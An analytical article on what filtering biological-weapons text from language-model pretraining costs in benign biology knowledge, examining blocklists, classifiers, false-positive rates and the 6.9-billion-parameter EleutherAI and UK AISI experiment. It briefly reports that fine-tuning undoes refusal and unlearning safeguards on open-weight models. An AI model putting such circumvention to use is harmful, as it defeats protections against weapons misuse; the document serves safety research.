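# What Filtering Biological Threat Data from Pretraining Costs in Benign Capability

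## What biothreat filtering removes and what counts as a benign cost

Biothreat filtering removes text about biological weapons, and about the science closest to them, from a language model's training data before training starts. Most of the public evidence dates from 2025. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment whose filter also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes another by EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Both teams found little or no loss on general tests. OpenAI also released its gpt-oss models with this kind of filtering.

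Virologists, vaccine developers and infectious-disease doctors use much of the literature that a biothreat filter targets. The benign capability cost is how much worse a filtered model serves them than an otherwise identical unfiltered model would.

### How a model acquires facts

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens or more. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. The model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict the next token.

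In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining partly trained copies of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, that the model could not have seen before. In one condition, the same passage appeared ten times, once every 100 training steps. The probability of the right answer rose sharply after each encounter, then fell as training continued on other text. The model learns a fact when these gains accumulate faster than they decay. From the rate of decay, they inferred a "learnability threshold", the interval between encounters beyond which the model never learns a fact, however long training lasts.

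The threshold is a hypothesis estimated from artificial facts, but it fits other findings on real ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93, at one OLMo checkpoint, between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the corpus and the probability that the model recalled it. According to *LMEnt* (2025), however, frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets, and when a fact appears in training may also matter.

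If this picture is roughly right, a filter can work without catching every dangerous document, as long as it makes the dangerous facts rare enough. But the same mechanism can also keep a model from learning harmless facts about related subjects. Suppose forty harmless papers in a corpus mention some fact about a livestock virus, and a filter wrongly discards thirty of them. The model may then never learn that fact, though it would still learn the basics of cell biology, which thousands of textbooks and web pages repeat. The benign losses should therefore be mostly in rare, specialised knowledge close to the filtered subject, but this prediction is deduced from the mechanism and still needs measuring.

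Many developers end pretraining with annealing, a short stage on higher-quality and more specialised text. Others call it midtraining, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for "any intermediate phase between training stages". *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes restarting OLMo 2's training on mixtures of text from chosen domains while lowering the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, linearly to zero. For an Arabic-centred model family, *Jais 2* (2026) reports the largest gains in the domains whose share was raised in the last 10% of training. Annealing therefore gives specialised text an influence out of proportion to its length. Filtering the main corpus but not the annealing data leaves a gap, while filtering the annealing data too broadly may reduce the model's ability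 in biology.

### Why remove knowledge before training

To keep a model from helping with weapons, developers can also train it to refuse certain requests, put monitoring software between it and its users, or try unlearning, which is further training intended to erase knowledge. These methods all start from a model that has already learned the material, whereas prompts can't draw out knowledge that a model never acquired. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from a long list of failed attempts that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it. Chen and colleagues add that unlearning struggles to eliminate harmful content without impairing other abilities.

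This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Anyone with the weights can run the model without monitoring and can fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of chosen text). O'Brien and colleagues report that such fine-tuning consistently undid earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* points out that nobody can recall an open model after its release.

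Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argued before these experiments that users could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues found that this took far more fine-tuning on filtered models than on models with other safeguards, but also that a filtered model can use dangerous information that someone pastes into the prompt. For the question of cost, it matters more that excessive filtering is harder to correct than an overcautious refusal policy, which a developer can loosen after release or relax for approved users. To correct excessive filtering, the developer has to find the missing biology and train on it, and only learns the size of the mistake after paying for the whole pretraining run.

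### Four quantities under one name

Accounts of filtering tend to speak of "capabilities" in general, and the word covers four things that can move independently.

Filtering is meant to remove target knowledge, the knowledge that the developer wants gone, so its loss does not count as a cost. A filter that leaves every score unchanged, including the score on target knowledge, has failed.

Adjacent knowledge is legitimate knowledge close in subject to the target, such as virology, immunology and infectious-disease medicine. It shares vocabulary with the target and often appears in the same documents, so this is where one would look for damage from filtering. Someone has to choose where to draw the line between the two. In a diagram of hazard levels, Li and colleagues put general biology with the knowledge to keep and expert-level virology with the knowledge to remove. A clinical virologist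 would count part of that removal as a benign cost.

Filtering can harm unrelated abilities, such as history or programming, only indirectly, for instance by discarding so much that the remaining corpus becomes less varied. O'Brien and colleagues report "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities" in their abstract. This claim covers only unrelated abilities, so it can be true of a model that has become worse at immunology.

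Filtering can require extra computation in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is running the filter, which O'Brien and colleagues put at 0.83% of the model's training compute for the most compute-intensive version of theirs. The second is the compute slowdown, which is how many times more training compute a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered model's loss on the same text. Rathi and Radford use it mainly to show that filtering works. A slowdown of 100 on weapons-related text would mean that the filtered model predicts such text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the compute. The same slowdown on immunology papers would measure harm to benign capability.

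### Why the comparison needs an unfiltered twin

A filtered model's test scores alone don't show how much benign capability the filter removed. Comparing the model with another company's doesn't show this either, because the two will differ in size, data and training method, any of which can affect scores more than the filter does. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) observes that nobody knows how the model would have performed without that exclusion.

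Measuring the cost of filtering requires a comparison model with the same design and training method, trained on the unfiltered corpus. The training budget must also match. If a filter removes a tenth of the corpus and the developer trains only on the rest, the filtered model trains on less text overall, and its scores reflect both that difference and the missing content. Chen and colleagues avoided this by building the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool, so that both models in a pair trained on equal numbers of examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models on 550 billion tokens, repeating some text for the filtered models because that total slightly exceeded one full pass through their smaller corpus.

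Replacing filtered documents with new text tests something slightly different from replacing them with repeated text. New text can teach the model things that repeated text mostly cannot, and if much of it is harmless biology, it may even raise scores on knowledge adjacent to the filtered material. A small measured loss of benign capability therefore reflects both the filter and the replacement text.

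A twin also requires a second complete pretraining run, which doubles the cost and produces a model the developer may not want to release. This largely explains why the public comparisons use small models. Rathi and Radford, whose largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, say they lacked the resources to train models large enough to measure actual dangerous capabilities, so they filtered out medicine as a stand-in.

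### Two tests and a score

Most of the evidence comes from two multiple-choice tests, both with four options per question, so that random guessing gives 25%.

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of *The WMDP Benchmark* by Li and colleagues, serves as a harmless stand-in for biothreat knowledge. Experts wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information, and removed anything they judged sensitive. The first release had 4,157 questions, 1,520 of them on biology, and the later published version has 3,668 in all.

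MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, is meant to measure the knowledge a model acquires in pretraining. Its 14,079 test questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine, and come largely from practice exams and course material.

O'Brien and colleagues classify four of the 57 subjects as biological: virology, medical genetics, and high-school and college biology. An average over all 57 can easily hide changes in those four. If a filtered model lost ten points in each of them and nothing elsewhere, and every subject counted equally, its MMLU average would fall by only 0.7 of a point. Something similar has happened with unlearning. When Li and colleagues applied their own unlearning method to a chat model with 7 billion parameters, its overall MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 57.0%.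 Its virology score dropped steeply, although college biology held up.

Raw accuracy misleads in another way, since a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the answers right. Chen and colleagues therefore report a relative score, which compares the twins after subtracting what guessing would earn:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − chance) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

In an invented example, the unfiltered twin gets 45% on WMDP-Bio and the filtered model gets 35%. Chance is 25%, so the relative score is (35 − 25) ÷ (45 − 25), or 0.5, which means the filter has removed half of the above-chance score. Dividing the raw accuracies would suggest a loss of only 22%. If the same pair gets 65% and 64% on MMLU, the relative score is 39 ÷ 40, or 0.975. A good filter produces a low relative score on the target benchmark and scores near 1 on all benign ones.

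The formula becomes unreliable when the unfiltered twin scores close to chance. If the unfiltered twin scores 29% and the filtered one 27%, the relative score is again 0.5, but a one-point change in the filtered model's accuracy would move it to 0.25 or 0.75. Small subject tests make this worse. Some MMLU subjects have only about 100 test questions, which gives a score near 50% a sampling error of about five points. Testing both twins on the same questions reduces the error on the difference between them, but not enough to detect a loss of a point or two.

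A test of benign capability can miss what filtering removes if the unfiltered model already does poorly on it. When Hendrycks and colleagues first ran MMLU, on which random guessing scores about 25%, the versions of GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, while the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%. Filtered versions of the smaller models would have shown no loss on MMLU, whatever the filter had removed. Models of that size have since become much better, but the problem remains for any test that is hard for the unfiltered model, and expert questions about viruses are hard for small models.

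The 2025 experiments therefore leave open whether the losses in benign capability stay small in much larger models. Chang and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each encounter with a fact than one with 1 billion, so a very large model might recover rare adjacent facts from the few harmless documents that a filter leaves behind. But without the filter, a very large model would also have learned far more expert knowledge, so filtering could remove more.

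The loss of benign capability may not stay small on expert tasks near the filtered subject. School and college exam questions draw mostly on facts that a corpus repeats many times, which filtering is least likely to affect. A virologist interpreting an unusual assay result depends on much rarer facts.

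## How filters pick documents, and the ordinary biology they discard

Whether a filtered model can still learn the rarer facts of virology depends on which documents the filter removes. The main corpus in the EleutherAI and UK AI Security Institute experiment holds 409,935,485 documents, too many for people to read, so a program has to sort them. People supply the rules and examples it uses, and its mistakes come from those rules and examples. Several developers have mentioned filtering harmful text out of pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that described precisely what it had removed, how, or how much. Their own filter and Anthropic's are the two designs with a usable public description.

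### A word list drawn from research papers

O'Brien and colleagues started from two sets of biomedical papers that Li and colleagues had assembled alongside the WMDP-Bio test. One set has 24,453 papers containing target knowledge, including those behind the test questions, and the other has 66,360 papers on general biology. In practice, a "dangerous" document in this experiment is one that resembles the papers behind the test.

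The first stage of the filter is a blocklist of words and phrases. To build it, the team gave 15,231 of the target papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, and asked for technical terms that would be "rare or nonexistent outside of scientific literature". In a second pass, the team used the same model to check whether each term, taken alone, related to biological risk. The team also required that at least 40% of a term's occurrences in the labelled papers be in target papers, which left 6,178 terms.

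Each of these steps lets a lot through. The first prompt separates scientific language from everyday language, but it doesn't separate dangerous biology from harmless biology. The 40% rule does address that distinction, but a term could pass it even if most of its occurrences were in general biology papers.

The effect is visible in the random sample of 100 terms that the team published. Some are what one would expect, such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola. Many others name things found in almost any molecular biology laboratory:

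- Taq DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA in the polymerase chain reaction (PCR)
- T4 DNA ligase, which joins pieces of DNA
- Dulbecco's modified Eagle medium, a standard liquid for growing cells
- a commercial kit for extracting DNA from blood and tissue

The sample also includes "memory B cells", "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies", "microcephaly", the HIV drug elvitegravir, and "bioinformatics", the name of an entire field.

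The rule flags any document with two or more of these terms. A botany paper that describes copying a gene with Taq polymerase and inserting it into a plasmid with T4 ligase is flagged, whatever else it discusses. Because the rule ignores document length, a long review article has many more chances to be flagged than an abstract does. One method Anthropic tried avoids this by measuring the density of suspicious names in a document.

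The simplest version of the filter, which O'Brien and colleagues call the strong filter, removes every flagged document. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million, and 9.36% of the annealing documents.

### A classifier for the flagged documents

For the second stage, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text, as a classifier to review the documents that the blocklist flags. It estimates the probability that each document contains target knowledge. In their diagram of the pipeline, the blocklist flags a sentence about covering your cough because it contains the word "pathogens", and the classifier then clears it.

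The team trained the classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. A web corpus contains lectures, news stories and exam questions as well as research papers, so the team had a smaller Llama model rewrite the target papers, and some of the general ones, as articles, lecture transcripts and exams. The team also had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged. The labelling prompt favoured removal, with instructions to count borderline texts as targets and to lean towards doing the same for technical text about COVID.

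How much the classifier removes depends on the threshold, the score above which it discards a document. O'Brien and colleagues set it at 0.0105, so a document is discarded if the classifier estimates just over a 1% probability that it contains target knowledge. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the filter would discard some documents that were almost 99% likely to be harmless. The classifier splits documents that are too long to read at once into chunks, scores each chunk separately, and removes the whole document if any chunk exceeds the threshold.

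At this setting, the two stages together removed 4.96% of the annealing documents, a little over half of those the blocklist had flagged. A version with a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02% of the annealing documents and 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

The main text's label "weakly filtered" can mislead, because the classifier reviewed only that model's annealing data. The blocklist alone filtered the much larger pretraining corpus, as it did for the strongly filtered model. Both models therefore lost 8.42% of their pretraining documents, about nine times as much as the 0.5 threshold would have removed. The team says it deliberately erred towards removing too much, to miss as little target knowledge as possible.

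### What the filtering costs in computation

The two-stage design exists mainly to save computation. Looking up words in a list takes so little that O'Brien and colleagues don't count it, and the classifier then processes only about a tenth of the documents. Applying both stages to the entire corpus, including preparation, used computation equal to 0.83% of training. The main weak filter used 0.61%, because the classifier wasn't run on the pretraining corpus.

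About 70% of that 0.83% went on preparation: generating the rewritten papers, labelling web pages and training the classifier. Running the classifier over the flagged documents took about 0.25% of the training computation. Preparation happens once, and a larger model needs far more computation for each token of training, so the percentage should shrink as models grow, as the team suggests it may.

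The overhead is larger when measured in machine time. Filtering took 80 Nvidia H100 processors about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours, compared with 15,632 for one complete training run. That is an overhead of about 18%, calculated from the team's figures. The processors evidently did far less arithmetic per hour than they do in training, which better engineering could probably fix. A developer can also reuse one filtered corpus for many models.

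### How often the blocklist is wrong

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on labelled documents they had set aside. In the set made up of the WMDP papers, rewrites of those papers and some non-biological text, the blocklist flagged 98.02% of the target documents (recall), and 58.28% of the documents it flagged were targets (precision). It sorted 68.75% of all documents correctly (accuracy).

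For benign capability, the figure of most interest is a fourth one, the false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless documents that the blocklist flags. It follows from the other three. Suppose the test set has 100 target documents and N harmless ones:

- Recall of 98.02% means that the blocklist flags 98.02 of the targets.
- Precision of 58.28% means that it flags 98.02 ÷ 0.5828 = 168.2 documents in total, of which 168.2 − 98.02 = 70.2 are harmless.
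- The correctly sorted documents are the 98.02 flagged targets and the N − 70.2 harmless documents left alone. Accuracy of 68.75% therefore means that (98.02 + N − 70.2) ÷ (100 + N) = 0.6875, which gives N ≈ 131.
- The false-positive rate is 70.2 ÷ 131, or about 54%.

The team's document counts support this arithmetic. Its test split contains 132 harmless documents for every 100 targets, excluding the separately labelled web pages.

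The blocklist flags more than half of the harmless documents in a test set that is largely general biology. The rate may be higher for biology papers alone, because the harmless documents also include texts on subjects such as law, economics and cybersecurity, which a list of biological terms should rarely catch. The general biology set also under-represents the harmless papers most like the targets, because Li and colleagues used keywords to exclude papers close to their biosecurity topics.

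### Why precision collapses on web text

A precision of 58% sounds tolerable, since most of what the blocklist flags is at least a real target. But precision depends on how common the targets are:

precision = (recall × share of targets) ÷ (recall × share of targets + false-positive rate × share of harmless documents)

Targets make up about 43% of the test set but are rare on the web. There are so many harmless pages on the web that even a low false-positive rate produces more false alarms than there are targets. For example, a hypothetical filter might catch 98% of targets and wrongly flag 1% of harmless documents. If one document in 100 were a target, half of what this filter removed would be harmless, and if one in 1,000 were, more than 90% would be.

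Llama's labels allow a rough estimate for the real corpus. Llama labelled 74,865 web documents that the blocklist had flagged. It classified 8,538 of them, or about 11%, as targets, even though its instructions were to count doubtful cases as targets. If that sample is typical, nearly nine out of ten web documents that the strong filter discarded were harmless. That would be about 30 million documents, or 7.5% of the main corpus.

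On the same assumptions, about 1% of web documents are targets, and the blocklist wrongly flags about 7.5% of harmless documents. That false-positive rate is far below the 54% on the test set because most web pages have nothing to do with biology, but precision still falls from 58% to 11%.

With its threshold at 0.5, the classifier gave a similar result, removing 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or about 11% of those the blocklist had flagged. The classifier was trained on Llama's labels, so the agreement isn't independent evidence, and neither figure shows that the labels were right. The agreement does suggest that the 0.5 threshold roughly reproduces Llama's labels, while the paper's main filters remove much that Llama would have kept.

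O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' accuracy on the training corpora, because labelling enough of such large collections would have been too hard. They infer high recall from the filtered models' near-chance results on WMDP-Bio. They also write that "our filters likely have high false-positive rates", meaning the filters probably flag many harmless documents.

### Anthropic's six classifiers

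Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to start from, so they made some. For harmless examples, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU. For harmful ones, a version of the same model without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP. They then compared six ways of recognising harmful text:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text
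- Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt containing a "constitution", a written set of rules about what counts as harmful
- two methods that flag a document if a model already exposed to weapons-related text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does; one acquired that exposure through fine-tuning, the other through examples in its prompt
- FastText, a very cheap classifier that looks at single words and pairs of words
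- a search for the names of particular hazardous things

They scored every method except the name search by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model was second at 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used the small model for the main scan.

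As a compromise, Chen and colleagues used the compute-intensive classifier only as a second step, after the small model, and pretrained models on the result. The combination did worse than the small model alone, and the pretrained model's score on weapons-related questions rose slightly instead of falling. Adding the name search to the small model brought no consistent improvement either.

They attribute the first result to differences between real pretraining documents and the synthetic ones used to test the classifiers. This is plausible, because the classifiers were tested on telling one chatbot's answers to hazardous questions from nearly the same chatbot's answers to exam questions. A real corpus contains clinical reviews that mention anthrax in one paragraph, histories of the Cold War and badly scanned lecture notes. They also suggest that what counts as harmful may be too nuanced to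 define in a prompt, while a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. Their experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

The F1 scores also say little about how much harmless text the filter removes. Suppose that the synthetic test set was half harmful and half harmless, and that a classifier reached an F1 of 0.94 with precision and recall both at 94%. It would then be wrongly flagging 6% of the harmless documents. If it made errors at the same rate on a corpus in which one document in a hundred is a target, only about 14% of what it flagged would be harmful. A developer can improve on that by raising the threshold, and Chen and colleagues chose a high one, 0.939, for their headline result. (Scores from different classifiers aren't on a common scale, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 0.0105 above.)

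Anthropic's researchers looked at samples of flagged text and report that it matched the harmful information they meant to remove. This is more reassuring than anything O'Brien and colleagues say about their own filter, and it may mean that Anthropic's filter is considerably more precise. But they don't publish a figure for its precision, the share of documents removed, or any of the removed text, so an outsider can't estimate how much ordinary biology the filter also removed.

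Later work on filtering treats classifier errors as a serious problem. Rathi and Radford, whose classifier for medical documents reached an F1 of 0.94, flipped labels at random and found filtering "highly sensitive to label noise". They add, however, that even a bad classifier can make a good filter. *DETER* (2026), which tests a way of suppressing knowledge during pretraining, notes that false positives remove potentially useful text, and leaves open how much they affect its own results. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) claims tolerance of mislabelled documents as one of the main advantages of a different approach, which confines the unwanted knowledge to a designated part of the model but makes training less efficient.

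### Twelve discarded documents

O'Brien and colleagues published two randomly chosen documents from each of six sources in the annealing data. All twelve went through both filtering stages, so they show what the more careful version of the filter removed.

| Source | Removed documents |
|---|---|
| Semantic Scholar (research papers) | A review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease; a study of small RNA molecules in the blood cells of hepatitis B patients |
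| Web pages | A report on immune cells and the rejection of transplanted lungs; a news item on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID |
| Wikipedia | The article on combination antibiotics; an article on a college basketball tournament that COVID cut short |
| StackExchange (questions and answers) | An explanation of a common artefact in single-cell RNA sequencing; advice on protecting compiled C# code from reverse engineering |
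| FLAN (examples of instructions) | An English-to-French translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring; a summary of an article about Ebola and other deadly viruses |
| Camel (science questions and answers) | An outline of how to study protein levels in prostate cancer; ways to modify amoxicillin against resistant bacteria |

None of the twelve documents is about weapons. Seven are ordinary biomedical science, and four have nothing to do with biology beyond, at most, a mention of COVID. Two documents per source is a tiny sample, and it isn't proportional to what the filter removed. Most of the removed documents came from Semantic Scholar and the web. Semantic Scholar supplied about 23% of the annealing text and the web about 50%, according to the unfiltered model's information page, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*.

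In other random samples, the team found that non-technical discussion of the pandemic's social and economic effects was a common false positive among web documents, even though the prompt used to build the blocklist had told Llama to leave out everyday pandemic words such as "covid" and "lockdown". Most of the removed StackExchange documents seemed to have been removed by mistake. Translation exercises may have confused the classifier, which was trained only on English text.

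Removing the basketball article loses almost no information, because many other pages cover college basketball. The hepatitis B study, however, reports measurements that may appear in only a few other documents, and the filter is likely to remove those too because they use the same vocabulary. At the 54% removal rate, a fact that appears in ten general biology papers would remain in only four or five of them.

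A count of false positives also leaves out the harmless knowledge that the filter is designed to remove. O'Brien and colleagues sort the removed Wikipedia articles into probable hits and probable mistakes, and they put articles on drugs and antimicrobial resistance among the probable hits. A perfectly accurate filter built to the same definition would still remove such articles, even though they are useful to a doctor treating a resistant infection.

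In their blog post about the experiment, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that "underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering", because removing close to a tenth of the training data had little effect on most benchmarks. This seems doubtful as a general rule, since most questions on those benchmarks don't depend on papers about hepatitis B or transplant rejection. O'Brien and colleagues also expect better filters to do the same job while removing far less. That seems right, because with the threshold at 0.5 the same pipeline removed about a ninth as many pretraining documents, although the model trained on that corpus kept more of the target knowledge. In the paper itself, they are more cautious and warn that removing so much data may affect a model in unpredictable ways that standard benchmarks don't cover.

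## The EleutherAI and UK AISI experiment at 6.9 billion parameters

To measure what a model loses without these documents, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on the full corpus and several others of the same size on filtered versions. The team released its results in August 2025 and published a revised paper, with the same main benchmark scores, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Averaged over four general tests, the filtered models scored between half a point below and almost two points above the unfiltered model, which suggests that filtering causes almost no loss of general capability. But the average combines a small loss on MMLU, the only one of the four tests that covers academic subjects, with a reading-test gain that probably has little to do with filtering.

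### Training the twins

All the models share the design of Pythia 6.9B, an earlier EleutherAI model. Each one trained on 500 billion tokens of English web pages and then 50 billion tokens of annealing data. O'Brien and colleagues explain in their blog post that only the training data differed between the models, so they can attribute differences in scores to the filter. They can do so only when the differences are larger than those between two runs on the same data.

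Half of the annealing text is web pages not used earlier in training. Another 30% is academic writing, and most of the rest is instructions with worked answers. The team included more scientific text than the developers of OLMo 2 had, because it wanted the unfiltered model to do well on WMDP-Bio. This makes the comparison more informative, because if the unfiltered model had learned little virology, filtering could not have reduced that knowledge by much.

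One complete run took about five days on 128 processors, and the computing contract for all the project's pretraining cost $476,000. To save money for the filtered versions, the team trained only long enough for the unfiltered model to pass 50% on WMDP-Bio. The unfiltered model's final score was 52.8%.

The experiment mainly compares the unfiltered model with the strongly and weakly filtered ones. For both filtered models, the team filtered the pretraining corpus with the blocklist alone. For the weakly filtered model, the classifier reviewed the flagged annealing documents, and the team replaced those removed with scientific text that the classifier had cleared.

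For one of the two remaining models, the classifier reviewed the flagged documents in both pretraining and annealing. For the other, it reviewed them only in pretraining, and the blocklist alone filtered the annealing data.

The team also released saved copies of the models from just before annealing, and only one of these was trained on the blocklist-filtered corpus. The strongly and weakly filtered models therefore seem to share their first 500 billion training tokens and differ only in the last 50 billion.

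### The scores

The team measured target knowledge with two versions of WMDP-Bio. The multiple-choice version has the 868 questions that remained after the team removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. The cloze version has 1,076 questions.

Besides MMLU, the experiment uses three general tests. PIQA covers everyday physical common sense, such as how to use household objects. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and the passages are chosen so that people can guess the word only after reading the whole passage. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

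All scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average of the four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 | 56.05 |
| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 | 55.53 |
| Weak filter | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 | 57.88 |
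| Classifier in both stages | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 | 57.37 |
| Classifier in pretraining only | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 | 56.22 |

The filters clearly removed target knowledge. On the cloze version of WMDP-Bio, the strongly filtered model scored no better than the 25% expected from guessing, and the weakly filtered model kept about 16% of the unfiltered model's above-chance score. On the multiple-choice version, the strongly filtered model kept 58% of the above-chance score and the weakly filtered model kept half. The blog post says the best filters reduced WMDP-Bio performance to nearly random chance, but this is true only of the cloze version. Some of the remaining multiple-choice score may come from test-taking skill.

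The strong filter removed nearly twice as many annealing documents as the weak one, yet its model scored 1.4 points higher on the multiple-choice questions about target knowledge, a difference of 12 questions out of 868. With that many questions, each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the difference is too small to show which model knows more.

O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of target material. Circuit breaking suppressed target knowledge better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on cloze questions. The team judged that both methods had similarly minor effects on general capabilities. Filtering's main advantage over circuit breaking is its greater resistance to later retraining.

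### The strong filter's loss on MMLU

The strongly filtered model scored 1.71 points lower on MMLU than the unfiltered model. Its relative score is (43.21 − 25) ÷ (44.92 − 25), or 0.914, so it lost about 9% of the unfiltered model's above-chance score. The blog post calls this a slight regression. In the paper, the team emphasises the average of the four general tests, which fell by half a point.

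That average is a poor measure of how much benign capability the filters removed. PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag test common sense and reading, which should hardly depend on biomedical papers. HellaSwag scores vary by less than half a point across all five models, which is good evidence that the filters did no broad damage. But including these three tests in the average makes any loss of academic knowledge look smaller.

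A loss of 1.7 points is probably too large to come from the choice of questions. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a score near 44% has a sampling error of about 0.4 points. The error on the difference between two models is at most about 0.6 points, or about a third of the loss, and probably less because both models answered the same questions. However, sampling error doesn't include randomness in training. Two models trained on the same data can score somewhat differently if, for example, they see the documents in a different order.

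Among the four filtered models, the loss seems to vary with how the annealing data was filtered. The two whose annealing data went through the blocklist alone scored 43.21 and 43.16. The two whose annealing data the classifier reviewed scored 44.82 and 43.91, an average of 1.2 points more. Text that a model sees late in training has an outsized influence, which could explain the gap. The scientific text that the team added for the weak filter may also have contributed.

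In the same comparison for the pretraining data, models with the harsher filter averaged half a point more on MMLU than models with the milder one. Removing more documents is unlikely to improve a model's general knowledge, so this half-point is presumably noise, and part of the 1.2-point difference could be noise too.

If the annealing effect is real, a developer could avoid much of the loss by carefully reviewing the data for this last stage of training. The review would add little computation, because the classifier needed only about a ninth as much for the annealing data as for the pretraining corpus.

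### The weak filter's gain on LAMBADA

The weakly filtered model averaged 57.88 on the four general tests, 1.83 points more than the unfiltered one. In the blog post, O'Brien and colleagues cite such improvements as evidence that filtering involves little sacrifice. Nearly all of the 1.83-point gain comes from LAMBADA, where the weakly filtered model scored about 7 points higher, enough to raise its average by 1.74 points. Without LAMBADA, the two models are practically tied, at 59.16 for the weakly filtered model and 59.04 for the unfiltered one.

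Removing biology papers is unlikely to make a model better at guessing the last word of a passage, and the model trained with the strong filter, which removed more, gained only 0.2 of a point.

Another of the team's experiments gives a better reason for doubt. The team wanted to check whether filtered models did badly on WMDP-Bio only because the filter had removed exam-style text and left them unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. It fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training material, after screening these with the blocklist. Both models gained about 2 points on WMDP-Bio, so the gap between them stayed at almost 10 points. The team reasonably concluded that the filtered model lacked the knowledge.

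In the same experiment, fine-tuning raised LAMBADA scores by 9.7 points for the unfiltered model, to 61.58, and by 7.6 points for the weakly filtered one, to 61.73. The weakly filtered model's lead almost disappeared. The fine-tuning used about 36 million tokens of exam questions, less than a hundredth of a percent of what the models had already processed, so it can hardly have taught them much about reading stories. LAMBADA scores evidently depend a good deal on something other than comprehension, perhaps on how readily a model gives a short, definite answer.

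### Two sets of scores for the unfiltered model

The fine-tuning experiment also raises a problem for the main results. Before fine-tuning, the team's scores for the unfiltered model differ from those in its main table, while its scores for the weakly filtered model are almost the same:

| Model | Where the scores appear | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Main results | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 |
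| Unfiltered | Experiment, before fine-tuning | 45.70 | 76.55 | 51.87 | 55.22 |
| Unfiltered | Experiment, after fine-tuning | 43.57 | 75.69 | 61.58 | 55.68 |
| Weak filter | Main results | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 |
| Weak filter | Experiment, before fine-tuning | 44.74 | 76.66 | 54.10 | 55.84 |
| Weak filter | Experiment, after fine-tuning | 41.58 | 76.22 | 61.73 | 55.70 |

The two sets of scores for the weakly filtered model differ by at most 0.22 points, about what one would expect from testing the same model twice with slightly different settings. For the unfiltered model, they differ by 0.8 points on MMLU and 4.8 points on LAMBADA. O'Brien and colleagues do not explain this difference or say whether both sets come from the same saved model. The most likely explanation is that they tested two different saved models, either from separate training runs or from different points in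 one run.

If so, two models trained without any filter can differ by almost 5 points on LAMBADA, and much of the weak filter's 7-point gain could be ordinary variation. If the team tested the same model twice, then some unreported change in the test conditions shifted the scores by the same amount. Either way, a gap of a few tenths of a point on MMLU, or of several points on LAMBADA, is weak evidence about the effect of filtering.

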